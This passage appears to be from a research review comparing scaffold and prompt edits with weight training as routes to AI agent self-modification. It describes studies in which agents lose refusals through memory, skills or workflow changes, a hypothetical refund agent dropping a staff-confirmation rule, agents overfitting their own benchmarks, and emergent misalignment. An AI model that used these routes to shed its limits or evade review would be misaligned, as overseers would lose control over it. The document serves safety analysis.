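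In theory, prompts made of ordinary text are more limited. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers to a given accuracy if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. A prompt much shorter than the answer loses its influence as the answer goes on. A sufficiently long prompt outweighs the question, so the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems.

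Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But these are worst-case results, and a method like GEPA can still find a good prompt for a particular job.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

A training method called context distillation can move the effect of a prompt into the weights, which the temporary patches do only in theory. Like Meituan's *CARE*, it trains a student copy of a model to match a teacher copy that sees more. Here the teacher receives a prompt and a question, while the student receives only the question. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early description of the method, compares using it repeatedly to giving the model a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity".

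In a version by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student writes an answer y to the question x. At each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher, which also sees the prompt c. It then reduces the average of

KL( student(· | x, y so far) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y so far) )

where KL is a measure of difference that is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Because the student learns from its own answers, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

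Ye and colleagues also applied the method to a model's notes on its own past attempts. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a small model succeeded 9.4% of the time without notes and 48.4% with the most useful notes in its context. After distillation, it succeeded 53.9% of the time without notes. Under a rule that covers only weight changes, the distillation would count as self-modification and the notes would not, although the lessons came from the same text.

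The refund agent could try a simpler form of this through a fine-tuning service. It would rewrite its prompt, save the conversations that followed, delete the prompt from them and submit them as training examples. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) reported that a model can repeat the process with new instructions, which overwrite the old ones.

Companies can save money by distilling long prompts into a model's weights, because they pay each time the model reads a prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) calls safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for distillation. If the delivery company distilled its rule about asking staff, the agent might still follow the rule after it was deleted from the prompt.

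Keeping a prompt after distilling it into a model can make the model less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models and then put the same prompts back. In eight of 14 set-ups, this lowered accuracy and often overturned answers that the model had got right without the prompt. This was probably because training had shaped the model's behaviour only for cases where the prompt was missing. An extra training term that rewarded consistent answers with and without the prompt reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups. So even after distillation, a prompt in the context and its counterpart in the weights can affect the model differently.

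### Weights that change during reading

A rule about weights also has to deal with models that alter some of their weights as part of normal operation. Linear attention, a cheaper form of attention, shows how this can happen. For each token it reads, the layer calculates two lists of numbers, a key k and a value u, and adds their product to a running matrix:

S ← S + ukᵀ

To retrieve information for a later token, the layer multiplies S by that token's query list q. If the layer has read one token with k = (1, 0) and u = (3, 5), then S has rows (3, 0) and (5, 0), and the query (1, 0) returns (3, 5). S works like a weight matrix, but it changes with every token. Researchers call such numbers fast weights, to distinguish them from the slow weights learned in training. Dherin and colleagues show that a matrix of this kind holds everything a piece of text contributes to linear attention.

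Some architectures train part of the network while it reads input, a technique called test-time training. This part starts with weights set in ordinary training and takes a small training step on each stretch of input, typically to predict or reconstruct it better. The system normally restores the starting weights before processing an unrelated input.

Taken literally, a rule that "an AI system must not change its weights" would prohibit a model of this type from reading a customer's complaint, but would allow a refund agent built on an ordinary transformer to rewrite its whole system prompt.

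If a drafter tried to close the second gap by extending the ban to anything with the same effect as a weight change, the ban could cover even a customer's greeting, because Dherin and colleagues' theorem applies to any text.

Ren and colleagues' definition of self-improvement covers only changes that outlast a task. A rule with the same limit would exempt fast weights that the system resets. It would still apply if the agent saved S at the end of one conversation and loaded it at the start of the next. The saved matrix would then serve the same purpose as a memory note, except that staff could not read it to check what the agent had stored about refunds.

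## How do scaffold changes and weight training compare in tests?

In tests on small open models, changing the scaffold has sometimes raised an agent's score as much as training its weights. But agents that reached the same score by different methods tended to fail in different ways, and each method fixed problems that the other didn't. The GEPA paper compared its method with reinforcement learning but didn't combine them. Several experiments from autumn 2026 also combine scaffold changes with weight training, which shows whether the two make the same improvements.

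Apart from the exact mathematical equivalence at a single step, a scaffold change and a weight change could be "functionally equivalent" in four senses: the resulting agents could have the same average score, the same behaviour on new inputs, the same reliability when they repeat a task, or the same cost and speed. Average scores have matched in some tests, but the evidence for the other three kinds of equivalence is much weaker.

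### The same average score

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested scaffold changes and weight training on travel planning. The agent looks up flights, hotels and attractions over many steps, then submits a multi-day itinerary, which a program scores. The researchers developed their changes on 48 tasks and took the final measurements on 72 held-out tasks. They used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion (4B) and 9 billion (9B) weights.

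They improved the scaffold first. In each round the agent attempted the 48 tasks four times, and a different model, Kimi K3, read a summary of the results and proposed two edits to the prompts, tools or control code. Fixed rules rejected edits that lowered the score or made certain failures more common. The 9B model's scaffold gained only a file of lessons, while the 4B model's also gained three new tools, including one that checks whether a plan is complete. The researchers then trained adapters on each model's best runs with its improved scaffold, and measured every combination on the held-out tasks:

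| Scaffold | Weights | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Improved | Original | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Original | With adapter | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Improved | With adapter | 0.379 | 0.449 |

Score differences below about 0.035 are within the noise, or below 0.05 if one of the scores comes from only two runs. For the 9B model, changing the scaffold and training the weights each raised the score by about the same amount, and combining them gave no further gain. For the 4B model, combining them gave most of the sum of the two separate gains.

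The experiment shows that training can replace much of what a scaffold does. But the adapter was trained on runs that the improved scaffold had made possible, so the experiment doesn't show how much training could have achieved without the scaffold.

To check that the content of those runs mattered, Tian and colleagues trained a placebo adapter for the 9B model on the same inputs, but shuffled the outputs so that each reply belonged to a different situation. Training on correctly formatted text with mismatched replies made the model worse. The placebo scored 0.152 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.379 for the untrained model on the same night, and took more than 50 turns per task instead of 19.

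Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, ran the two routes separately from the same starting point, and also alternated between them. Their models had 2 billion weights, or 4 billion for chess. These are the best test accuracies each method reached:

| Task | Scaffold search alone | Weight training alone | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | 38.29% | 38.27% | 48.34% |
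| Competition mathematics | 0.42% | 15.42% | 24.79% |
| Chess puzzles | 19.82% | 22.17% | 29.83% |

The tie in question answering is almost exact, but every method's score is slightly inflated because Kim and colleagues used the test questions themselves to pick the point at which each method did best. The original scaffold was also very basic. It returned one short passage per search and stopped the agent after two turns, which left a lot of room to improve the scaffold.

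*CoTrace* (2026) compares the two kinds of change on 102 tasks in a computer terminal. A 9B model solved 78 tasks at first, 82 with either new weights or a new scaffold, and 86 with both, so the gains added up exactly. With a 4B model, the outcome depended on the training method. Reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 67 to 79, and none of the proposed scaffolds helped. When the researchers instead trained the model on examples of successful runs, no weight update helped, but a new scaffold raised the number solved from 65 to 69. The researchers used these same tasks to decide which changes to keep, and repeated runs differ by about two tasks.

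### Failures of process and failures of content

Tian and colleagues explain their results by sorting failed runs by type. In a process failure, the agent runs into trouble while working toward an answer, such as repeating the same tool call, running out of steps, or getting stuck on one of the scaffold's own restrictions. In a content failure, the agent has no such trouble but delivers a poor plan. They put plans full of unsupported claims in a separate class. They hypothesize that scaffold changes repair process failures, while content failures need training.

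A plan that never arrives scores zero, so

average score = share of tasks with a plan × average score of those plans

When the scaffold improved, the 4B model's overall score on the development tasks rose from about 0.16 (0.59 × 0.266) to about 0.29 (0.88 × 0.332). The first factor is the share of tasks on which the agent delivered a plan, and the second is the average score of those plans. The second factor rose mostly because the agent delivered plans for a different set of tasks. On tasks where it delivered a plan with both scaffolds, the improved scaffold's plans scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the bare one's.

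A scaffold that only gets more plans delivered can't raise the average above the quality of the plans the model already writes. This would explain why the same procedure failed on three other small models, whose delivered plans scored only 0.13 to 0.17. One of them began delivering more plans, but they were worse.

The 9B model scored almost the same with the improved scaffold (0.44) as with the adapter alone (0.45), but content failures made up 19% of its held-out runs with the scaffold and 5% with the adapter alone. A rule that used only scores to decide whether two versions were the same agent would not detect this difference.

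The two methods also had different strengths in question answering, where they tied. Scaffold search raised the share of runs in which the agent retrieved a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%, largely by rewriting queries and returning more documents. Weight training improved retrieval only modestly, but when the agent had retrieved the right document, the trained model answered correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 57% for the model with the new scaffold. The two methods' averages on particular sets of questions differed by up to five points, with each ahead on some sets.

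Mathematics is harder to fit into the scheme. The 2B model's main problem seems to be one of process, because 96% of its answers hit the length limit before they were finished. Scaffold search tried shorter limits on each reply and an extra step to recover a final answer, but these changes had almost no effect. Weight training cut the share of unfinished answers to 31%.

After a short round of weight training, scaffold search began to work. It raised the share of responses with a readable final answer by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the scaffold-only search, and used a tenth as many runs. So fixing a process failure can still require training when the model doesn't respond to scaffold changes. Nguyen and colleagues had more success with control rules, but their rules corrected specific mistakes that the model could stop making when told to.

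### Rules for unsolved tasks, training for reliability

*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the refund agent. Its agent runs on Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, and serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The agent has to follow a written policy, which it reads from skills. A conversation counts as a success only if the final database is correct and the customer has received the required information.

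In each of two rounds, the agent served a new batch of customers. The original model then reviewed the failed conversations and wrote rules to add to the skills. It attributed 56% of the failures to guidance that was missing, unclear or in a file the agent hadn't opened, and the other 44% to the agent not following clear guidance it had read. After the rules were added, reinforcement learning trained an adapter on the agent's own conversations.

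For the two-by-two test, Zhang and colleagues combined the original and final rules with the original and final weights. They ran each of 114 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks four times. The table gives the average success rate and, after the slash, the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded:

| Version | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% / 48.2% | 56.0% / 38.0% |
| New rules only | 77.4% / 48.2% | 68.5% / 48.0% |
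| Trained weights only | 78.3% / 54.4% | 62.5% / 52.0% |
| Both | 85.1% / 66.7% | 75.5% / 60.0% |

The second figure measures reliability. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, it succeeds four times in a row with probability p⁴, which is 66% when p is 0.9 and 96% when p is 0.99. In the shop, the new rules and the trained weights produced nearly the same average success rate, but the rules alone didn't raise the second figure at all.

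The division is clearer when the tasks are grouped by how the original agent did on them. On the 15 airline tasks it had never solved, the success rate was 27% with the rules alone and 5% with the weights alone. On tasks it had solved every time, the success rate with the weights alone was 99% in the airline and 95% in the shop, compared with 93% and 87% with the rules alone.

An agent usually does a little worse when it retries tasks chosen because it had solved them every time, so the rules did not necessarily make this one less reliable. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues grouped the tasks by the results of two of the original agent's attempts and scored it on the other two. The original agent succeeded on the "always solved" airline tasks 90% to 93% of the time. The rules left that rate about the same, and training raised it to 98% or 99%.

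The 27% needs a qualification too. Zhang and colleagues had split the airline's policy into separate skills and put the table of free baggage allowances only in the booking skill. An agent changing an existing reservation needs the table but often didn't open the booking file. Fourteen of the 15 unsolved tasks depended on how the policy had been divided, so many of the rescues repaired a fault that the researchers had introduced into the scaffold. The rules also did better in the shop, but there were only eight unsolved tasks there, and a more careful comparison put the rules' lead at only 4 to 7 points.

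Since the refund agent already knows how to pay a refund, this suggests that a saved note about small refunds and a training run with the same aim would differ mainly in how consistently they change its behavior. The agent might skip staff confirmation in most conversations with the note, and would probably skip it in nearly all of them after training.

### Gains that stayed in the scaffold

The baggage table also shows that training failed to teach the model the allowance formula. One of the new rules copied the formula into the skill for changing reservations, and the adapter trained with that rule in its context. Because the model could always read the formula during training, it never had to remember it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the new rules and kept the adapter, the agent failed all 28 baggage conversations in which it didn't open the booking file, as the original agent had.

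This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' result, in which adapters did take over the scaffold's gains. But Tian and colleagues trained the model to imitate its best runs, while Zhang and colleagues rewarded successful outcomes. The lessons also differed, since handing in a plan on time is a habit and a baggage allowance is a fact. A method such as context distillation, which hides the text from the model being trained, might have moved the formula into the weights.

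No training method could have reproduced the main improvement in Tian and colleagues' second experiment, in which the 9B model carried out website tasks from the WebArena-Lite benchmark. Thirteen rounds of scaffold edits raised the model's success rate on 117 new tasks from 25.6% to 34.4%. Most of the improvement on the development tasks came from one edit, which kept the last two web pages in the context instead of only the latest.

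Adapters trained on the successful runs didn't help. They scored 21.6% and 23.1% with the original scaffold and 32.7% and 33.1% with the improved one, all within noise of the untrained model's scores. A model that no longer receives the earlier page can't recover its contents from its weights, because the page is different every time. Tian and colleagues conclude that gains from changing what a model writes can move into the weights, while gains from changing what it sees stay in the scaffold. They tested only one benchmark of each kind, but the reason the second kind of gain stays in the scaffold is fairly general.

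So weight training can't fully replace scaffold changes either. An agent allowed to train its weights but not change its scaffold would also miss some improvements.

### New tasks and unfamiliar scaffolds

A higher score on the tasks used to develop a scaffold may say little about how the agent behaves elsewhere. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, took scaffolds that automatic methods had improved and divided each gain into parts:

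gain = overfitting + extra computing + remainder

To measure overfitting, the researchers disabled shortcuts that exploited quirks of the benchmark and recorded how far the score fell. To measure the effect of extra computing, they gave the original scaffold as much computing per task as the new one used, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote. Only the gain left after accounting for both effects could be a real improvement in how the agent works.

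In the 21 cases with a clear gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. In five of them, the new scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks. In the oddest case, a scaffold for a model with 0.8 billion weights doing simulated household chores grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task in the development set without calling the model. The editor had written a program that relied on the objects' usual locations. Results were better in software engineering, where most of the gain came from neither overfitting nor extra computing.

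Training can also overfit a model to its scaffold. *CoTrace* tested its trained 9B models with scaffolds they hadn't trained on. With the unimproved scaffold, the model trained on successful examples solved an average of 18.3 of 89 unfamiliar terminal tasks, compared with 18.7 for the untrained model. On a set of software problems, using a scaffold made by others, the same trained model solved 24.7% and the untrained model solved 34.7%. The trained model solved 35.0% when it used the scaffold it had trained on.

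Gains from scaffold changes and from weight training can both carry over to new tasks, as they did in the travel-planning and customer-service tests. But a model's test results with one scaffold may not apply after the agent switches to another, even though its weights are the same.

### Cost and speed

As with GEPA, finding a better scaffold usually takes fewer trial runs than training. In question answering, Kim and colleagues reached the same accuracy with 30,720 agent runs of scaffold search as with 530,432 runs of weight training. These figures leave out the computing used by Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote the new scaffolds. A round of scaffold search also doesn't always use less computing time. In *CoTrace*, a round of scaffold changes alone took 25 hours of graphics-processor time for the 9B model, compared with 47 when the round also included training on examples. For the 4B model,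 the scaffold-only round took longer, at 64 hours compared with 43.

After the change is made, a scaffold edit can take more compute to use than weight training, because the model rereads the added text at every use. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capability trained into the weights avoids this extra compute. In the customer-service experiment, two rounds of new rules made the shop's skills 69% longer and the airline's 83% longer, although the agent opened only the files it needed.

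A good scaffold can also reduce the number of steps an agent takes. When Tian and colleagues gave Kimi K3 one of their improved scaffolds, its average on held-out planning tasks fell from 23.3 steps to 10.1. A scaffold edit also needs no training run, so an agent could use one to change its behaviour between one customer and the next.

### Who wrote the edits

Most of these experiments show what a scaffold change can do, but not that the agent could have made the change alone. Kimi K3 wrote the edits for the much smaller models in the travel-planning test, and frontier models wrote them in *CoTrace*. An agent could try to get such help, as it could try to use a fine-tuning service, but it would need access to a stronger model.

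In the customer-service test, the 12B model edited its own rules, and Zhang and colleagues screened the edits. Programs checked its quotations and blocked rules that named particular records. The model also had to review each rule twice, looking for a customer case where the rule would break the policy. After these checks, 180 of 220 proposed edits remained. The agent then repeated the tasks with and without each batch of edits, and only 27 of 60 batches made enough difference to keep.

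The model also received the correct final state of the database for each failed conversation, which the refund agent would not normally have. The editor was always the original model, even after the agent began using the trained adapter. People designed this setup, but no stronger model supplied the ideas.

Other work suggests that small models can write useful edits. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained an 8B model to edit its own scaffold, and on text classification it did about as well as a method that relies on an outside frontier model. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, concludes that once a model follows instructions well enough, its proposed edits are about as good as a frontier model's. The survey's explanation is that spotting what went wrong in a record is easier than doing the whole task.

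### From small models to frontier agents

None of these experiments trained a frontier model, so none compares scaffold changes with weight training on one. The largest model in the direct comparisons had 12 billion weights. For frontier agents, the evidence covers only scaffold changes, and it is mixed.

The survey reports that models of middling ability gain the most. Weak models have trouble following the added rules, and frontier models benefit mainly on long, complicated tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also cites a finding that the strongest models gain less than those in the middle. Gains also depend on how much room a model has to improve on the task. In one test in *HarnessX* (2026), GPT-5.4 gained 14.5 points and a 9B model only 1.1, because the small model started at 93.5%.

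Kimi K3's held-out score in travel planning rose from 0.402 to 0.451 with an improved scaffold, a smaller gain than either Qwen model's. A co-author ran that test on a separate machine, and there is no estimate of its noise.

Ding and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 edit its own scaffold, the closest any of these tests comes to a frontier agent modifying itself. Its mathematics score rose by 48.6 points, all of which they attributed to overfitting. Three quarters of its gain on creative tasks came from extra computing, and it made no gain in software engineering. A frontier agent can therefore raise its own score by editing text, but the higher score may reflect little real improvement.

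The need for the right information seems most likely to carry over to frontier agents. Zhang and colleagues gave the divided airline policy to GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, all set to a low level of reasoning. Across the three models, 41 of 50 baggage conversations succeeded when the model opened the booking file, compared with 16 of 70 when it didn't. These better models still usually failed without the file, so a scaffold edit that supplied it should help a frontier agent too.

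It is harder to predict whether training would still have the advantage in reliability. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 86% of its attempts at the shop tasks but in all four attempts on only 71% of the tasks, so it could still become more consistent. To test whether new instructions could improve consistency as much as training does, someone would have to fine-tune a frontier model and run the same two-by-two comparison.

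## Do the dangers carry over to the substitute routes?

An agent can become more dangerous through changes to its text and code alone. In several experiments, agents whose weights stayed the same carried out more harmful requests after gaining notes, skills or new control code. It is less clear whether such changes are as dangerous as weight changes, and there are good reasons to worry more about weight changes.

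A ban on self-modification is meant to prevent four dangers: an agent may gain abilities that nobody has reviewed, its goals or conduct may drift, it may remove limits that people set, and it may change faster than people can check. The evidence on unreviewed abilities is mixed. Scaffold edits have raised small models' scores as much as training has, but Claude Opus 4.8 made little real progress when it edited its own scaffold. The evidence for the other three dangers is more direct.

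### What each kind of change did to safety

Shao and colleagues tested all the main routes: changes to the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the code that arranges the steps of a task).

In the model route, some systems write their own training tasks and learn by solving them. Every model tested this way became less safe, although the self-made data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over a 200-step training run. Another agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

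Memory did similar damage without any training. A programming agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised what it had learned. With that summary in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The developer had trained the refusals into the weights, but leaving the weights unchanged did not preserve that limit.

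On the workflow route, an automatic search rearranged the steps of another programming agent to raise its score on coding problems. The winning version made three attempts at each task and combined them, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned to do. The agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the final step tended to select the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. A reviewer reading the new workflow would probably have seen nothing wrong with it.

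In the tool tests, agents first wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then met a similar job with a security trap in it. Across eight models, they handled the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Without a before-and-after comparison, this doesn't show how much of the risk came from saving and reusing the tool. When agents considered adopting public code in which the researchers had hidden malicious parts, even the most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. Prompting that model to check for safety before adopting the code raised its refusal rate to 69.0%.

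Conduct can also change quickly. In one of the memory tests, a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent behaved safely until about round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. The trigger was an unreasonable refund, granted between rounds 50 and 60, that earned a high rating. If staff reviewed the refund agent's notes every Friday, a note about such a case could affect customers for several days before anyone read it.

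### Harmless notes that weaken refusals

Harmless notes can also make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests, so deleting only the harmful ones would not solve the problem. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. On three benchmarks, all seven models carried out more of these requests than before. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

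The agents' notes described how to get things done but contained little about when to stop. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless by itself. Safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer, but they then also refused harmless requests.

The longer prompt alone might have distracted the models, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the test where agents kept adding notes as they worked, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web requests with its notes and 38% with the extra instructions, close to its original 37%. The content of the notes therefore caused most of the increase.

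Training has the same problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models picked up bad behaviour from examples that were all appropriate in their original setting. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. An inspector who checked each note or training example separately could miss the danger.

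### Unsafe skills in later sessions

Saved skills can carry harm from one session to another. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, give the example of a user who asks a programming agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new project. The agent follows its saved skill and leaks that project's files too, though the same request would have been safe without the skill.

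To measure this, Mao and colleagues wiped everything between tasks except the saved skills. They tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills, all on the same model. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm during benign tasks in a new session. Nine of the 21 tasks in each test sequence were deliberately malicious, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

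Saving skills made the agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but made them more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17. A developer who chose a method only for its usefulness would miss the added risk. On one agent, checking skills when the agent saved them and again when it retrieved them cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. A rule that covered only weight changes would not give anyone a reason to run these checks.

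### Narrow bad examples in training and in context

Fine-tuning can also cause bad behaviour on subjects far from the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on insecure code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

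Bad examples in the context can do something similar while the weights stay fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, showed models eight examples of reckless advice and then asked about other things. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a small model on advice from the same published collection. The shares of misaligned answers were about the same size:

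| Subject of the bad advice | Training, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights | Context, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 34.5% | about 30% |
| Extreme sports | 27.3% | about 32% |

The models, questions and scoring rules differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Training can also produce higher rates of misaligned answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate of over 40% for a model with 7 billion weights.

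The two effects differ more in how widely they occur. Liu and colleagues found that bad examples in the context had a smaller effect on Grok 4.1 and none on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. A range of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. Training has produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and in open models from several families. The evidence so far suggests that training causes it in more models than bad examples in the context do, although nobody in these studies fine-tuned the newest frontier models.

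The effect of context also depends on how it is presented. Gemini gave misaligned replies less than 1% of the time when it received the same reckless answers as documents to consult, but the rate rose to 68% in one test when the researchers asked it to continue in the style of the documents. An agent may be more likely to continue behaviour it finds in a record of its own past replies than in a document, which would make bad examples in memory risky.

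A system message that labelled the examples as untrusted evidence cut the rate from 40–56% to zero. This defence is easy to add, but an agent that can rewrite its own system prompt could delete it.

### Restoring the self-description but keeping the memory

If staff notice that an agent has rewritten its instructions, they can put the old ones back. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether this also restores the agent's behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and had a written self-description, like OpenClaw's SOUL.md. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, while the edited one called for short, decisive, action-oriented answers with few caveats.

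In a training phase, the agent with the edited description dealt with users who preferred speed and confidence, and it decided what to remember. Tallam then compared four conditions on five tasks: installing a security patch with incomplete information, handling a suspicious payment, advising on how to announce a data breach, approving a supplier's contract, and releasing an urgent software fix. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers:

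| Condition | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Strength of the edited trait | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

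The edit had raised the trait score from 2.0 to 7.0. With the original description restored, the score fell only to 5.4, so the share of the shift that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Anyone who checked only the self-description would have seen a careful agent, while its answers still resembled those of the decisive one.

This is a very small test. It used one family of models, and every average is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each comes from just five scores. The scores may also reflect the scoring model's own standard for a decisive answer.

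A simpler explanation than drift is that the memories recorded that users liked fast, confident answers, which gave any agent that read them a reason to answer that way, whatever its description had been. Tallam did not test an agent that had collected the same memories under the original description. But for a rule about self-modification, the cause matters less than the fact that restoring one file left most of the change in place.

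Tallam followed this with a ten-task pilot on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing the scoring model with a numerical measure of how far the meaning of each answer had moved. After the description was restored, the answers were still on average about 0.8 times as far from the original ones as they had been with the edit and memory together. But the memory was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam acknowledges that any change to the context might move the answers this much, so the pilot adds little support. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with padding is better evidence that the content of a memory matters.

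### The case for singling out weights

Someone could still defend a weight-only rule on the grounds that prompts and memory are easier to inspect than weights. Staff can restore an old prompt, compare it with the current one, and search the memory for the word "refund", whereas a new weight file gives them only a huge list of slightly different numbers. Removing the accumulated memory also substantially reduced unsafe answers in *MemEvoBench*.

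Specialists have better but still limited tools. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for comparing two versions of a model. Some show where the versions differ internally, and others show which internal features changed or which ones affect behaviour. None lets an auditor fully explain how a particular round of training caused a particular change in behaviour.

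Weights also determine how the model responds to all its other instructions. As Tallam puts it, "A change to weights alters the interpreter of the instruction." If training taught the refund agent to treat requests for staff confirmation as a formality, the confirmation rule would still be in its prompt, unchanged, and a reviewer who read every file in the scaffold would find nothing wrong. If the same model also reviews its own notes, that review may be less reliable too.

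Tests can also miss problems that come from training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including further training on good examples. After these remedies, models could pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues, which are hard to list in advance.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misbehaviour was worst on questions the original model represented internally as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance from that data and malice in the answers was −0.73. An inspector who didn't know what was in the training data could easily test the wrong questions. The researchers found no such pattern when a prompt told a model to act maliciously.

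Some evidence counters this pessimism. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal feature that distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before ordinary tests showed a problem. They also used just 200 good examples to reverse the effects of training on insecure code, though *Conditional misalignment* gives reason to doubt that such a repair is always complete. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of five small components in their finance model with the original model's output, and misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. The same method worked less well on their medical model, where the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%.

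### Where the case is weaker

Someone can read a text without knowing what effect it will have. The notes in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were readable and harmless, and the workflow that stopped refusing looked innocent. Ciaperoni and colleagues apply their argument to prompts as well as training. In their invented example, a medical chatbot recommends emergency help in 90% of urgent cases, but in only 20% after someone adds a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. An auditor could read that prompt in seconds and still not understand why the rate fell.

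Weight changes can also be easier to undo than they seem. A company that kept the old weight file can load it again, and if the provider trained an adapter, the company can stop using it. Either step removes the whole weight change at once, although it doesn't undo anything the agent did or saved in the meantime. Deleting a bad note, on the other hand, may not be enough, because the note may already have led to other notes, a skill and a changed tool. Staff could restore the entire scaffold from a backup, but they would lose everything useful the agent had learned since the backup was made. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair the later changes caused by a bad piece of stored information.

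The number of notes also makes them hard to review. Suppose the refund agent has 2,000 conversations a day and saves a note after one in ten. If a person needs two minutes to check each note, the day's 200 notes will take almost seven hours. The company could have another model check them, but then their safety depends on that model's judgement. An agent can also order a fine-tuning run that finishes within hours, but weight changes are likely to be far fewer than notes.

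Tallam's own framework combines these considerations. It divides an agent into five layers and gives each a "governance load", a rough measure of how hard it is to keep under control:

load = rate of change × effect on behaviour × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

Tallam chose the values below to illustrate the idea and did not measure them:

| Layer | Rate of change | Effect on behaviour | Reversibility | Observability | Load |
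|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes made in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Alignment training before release | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Initial training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

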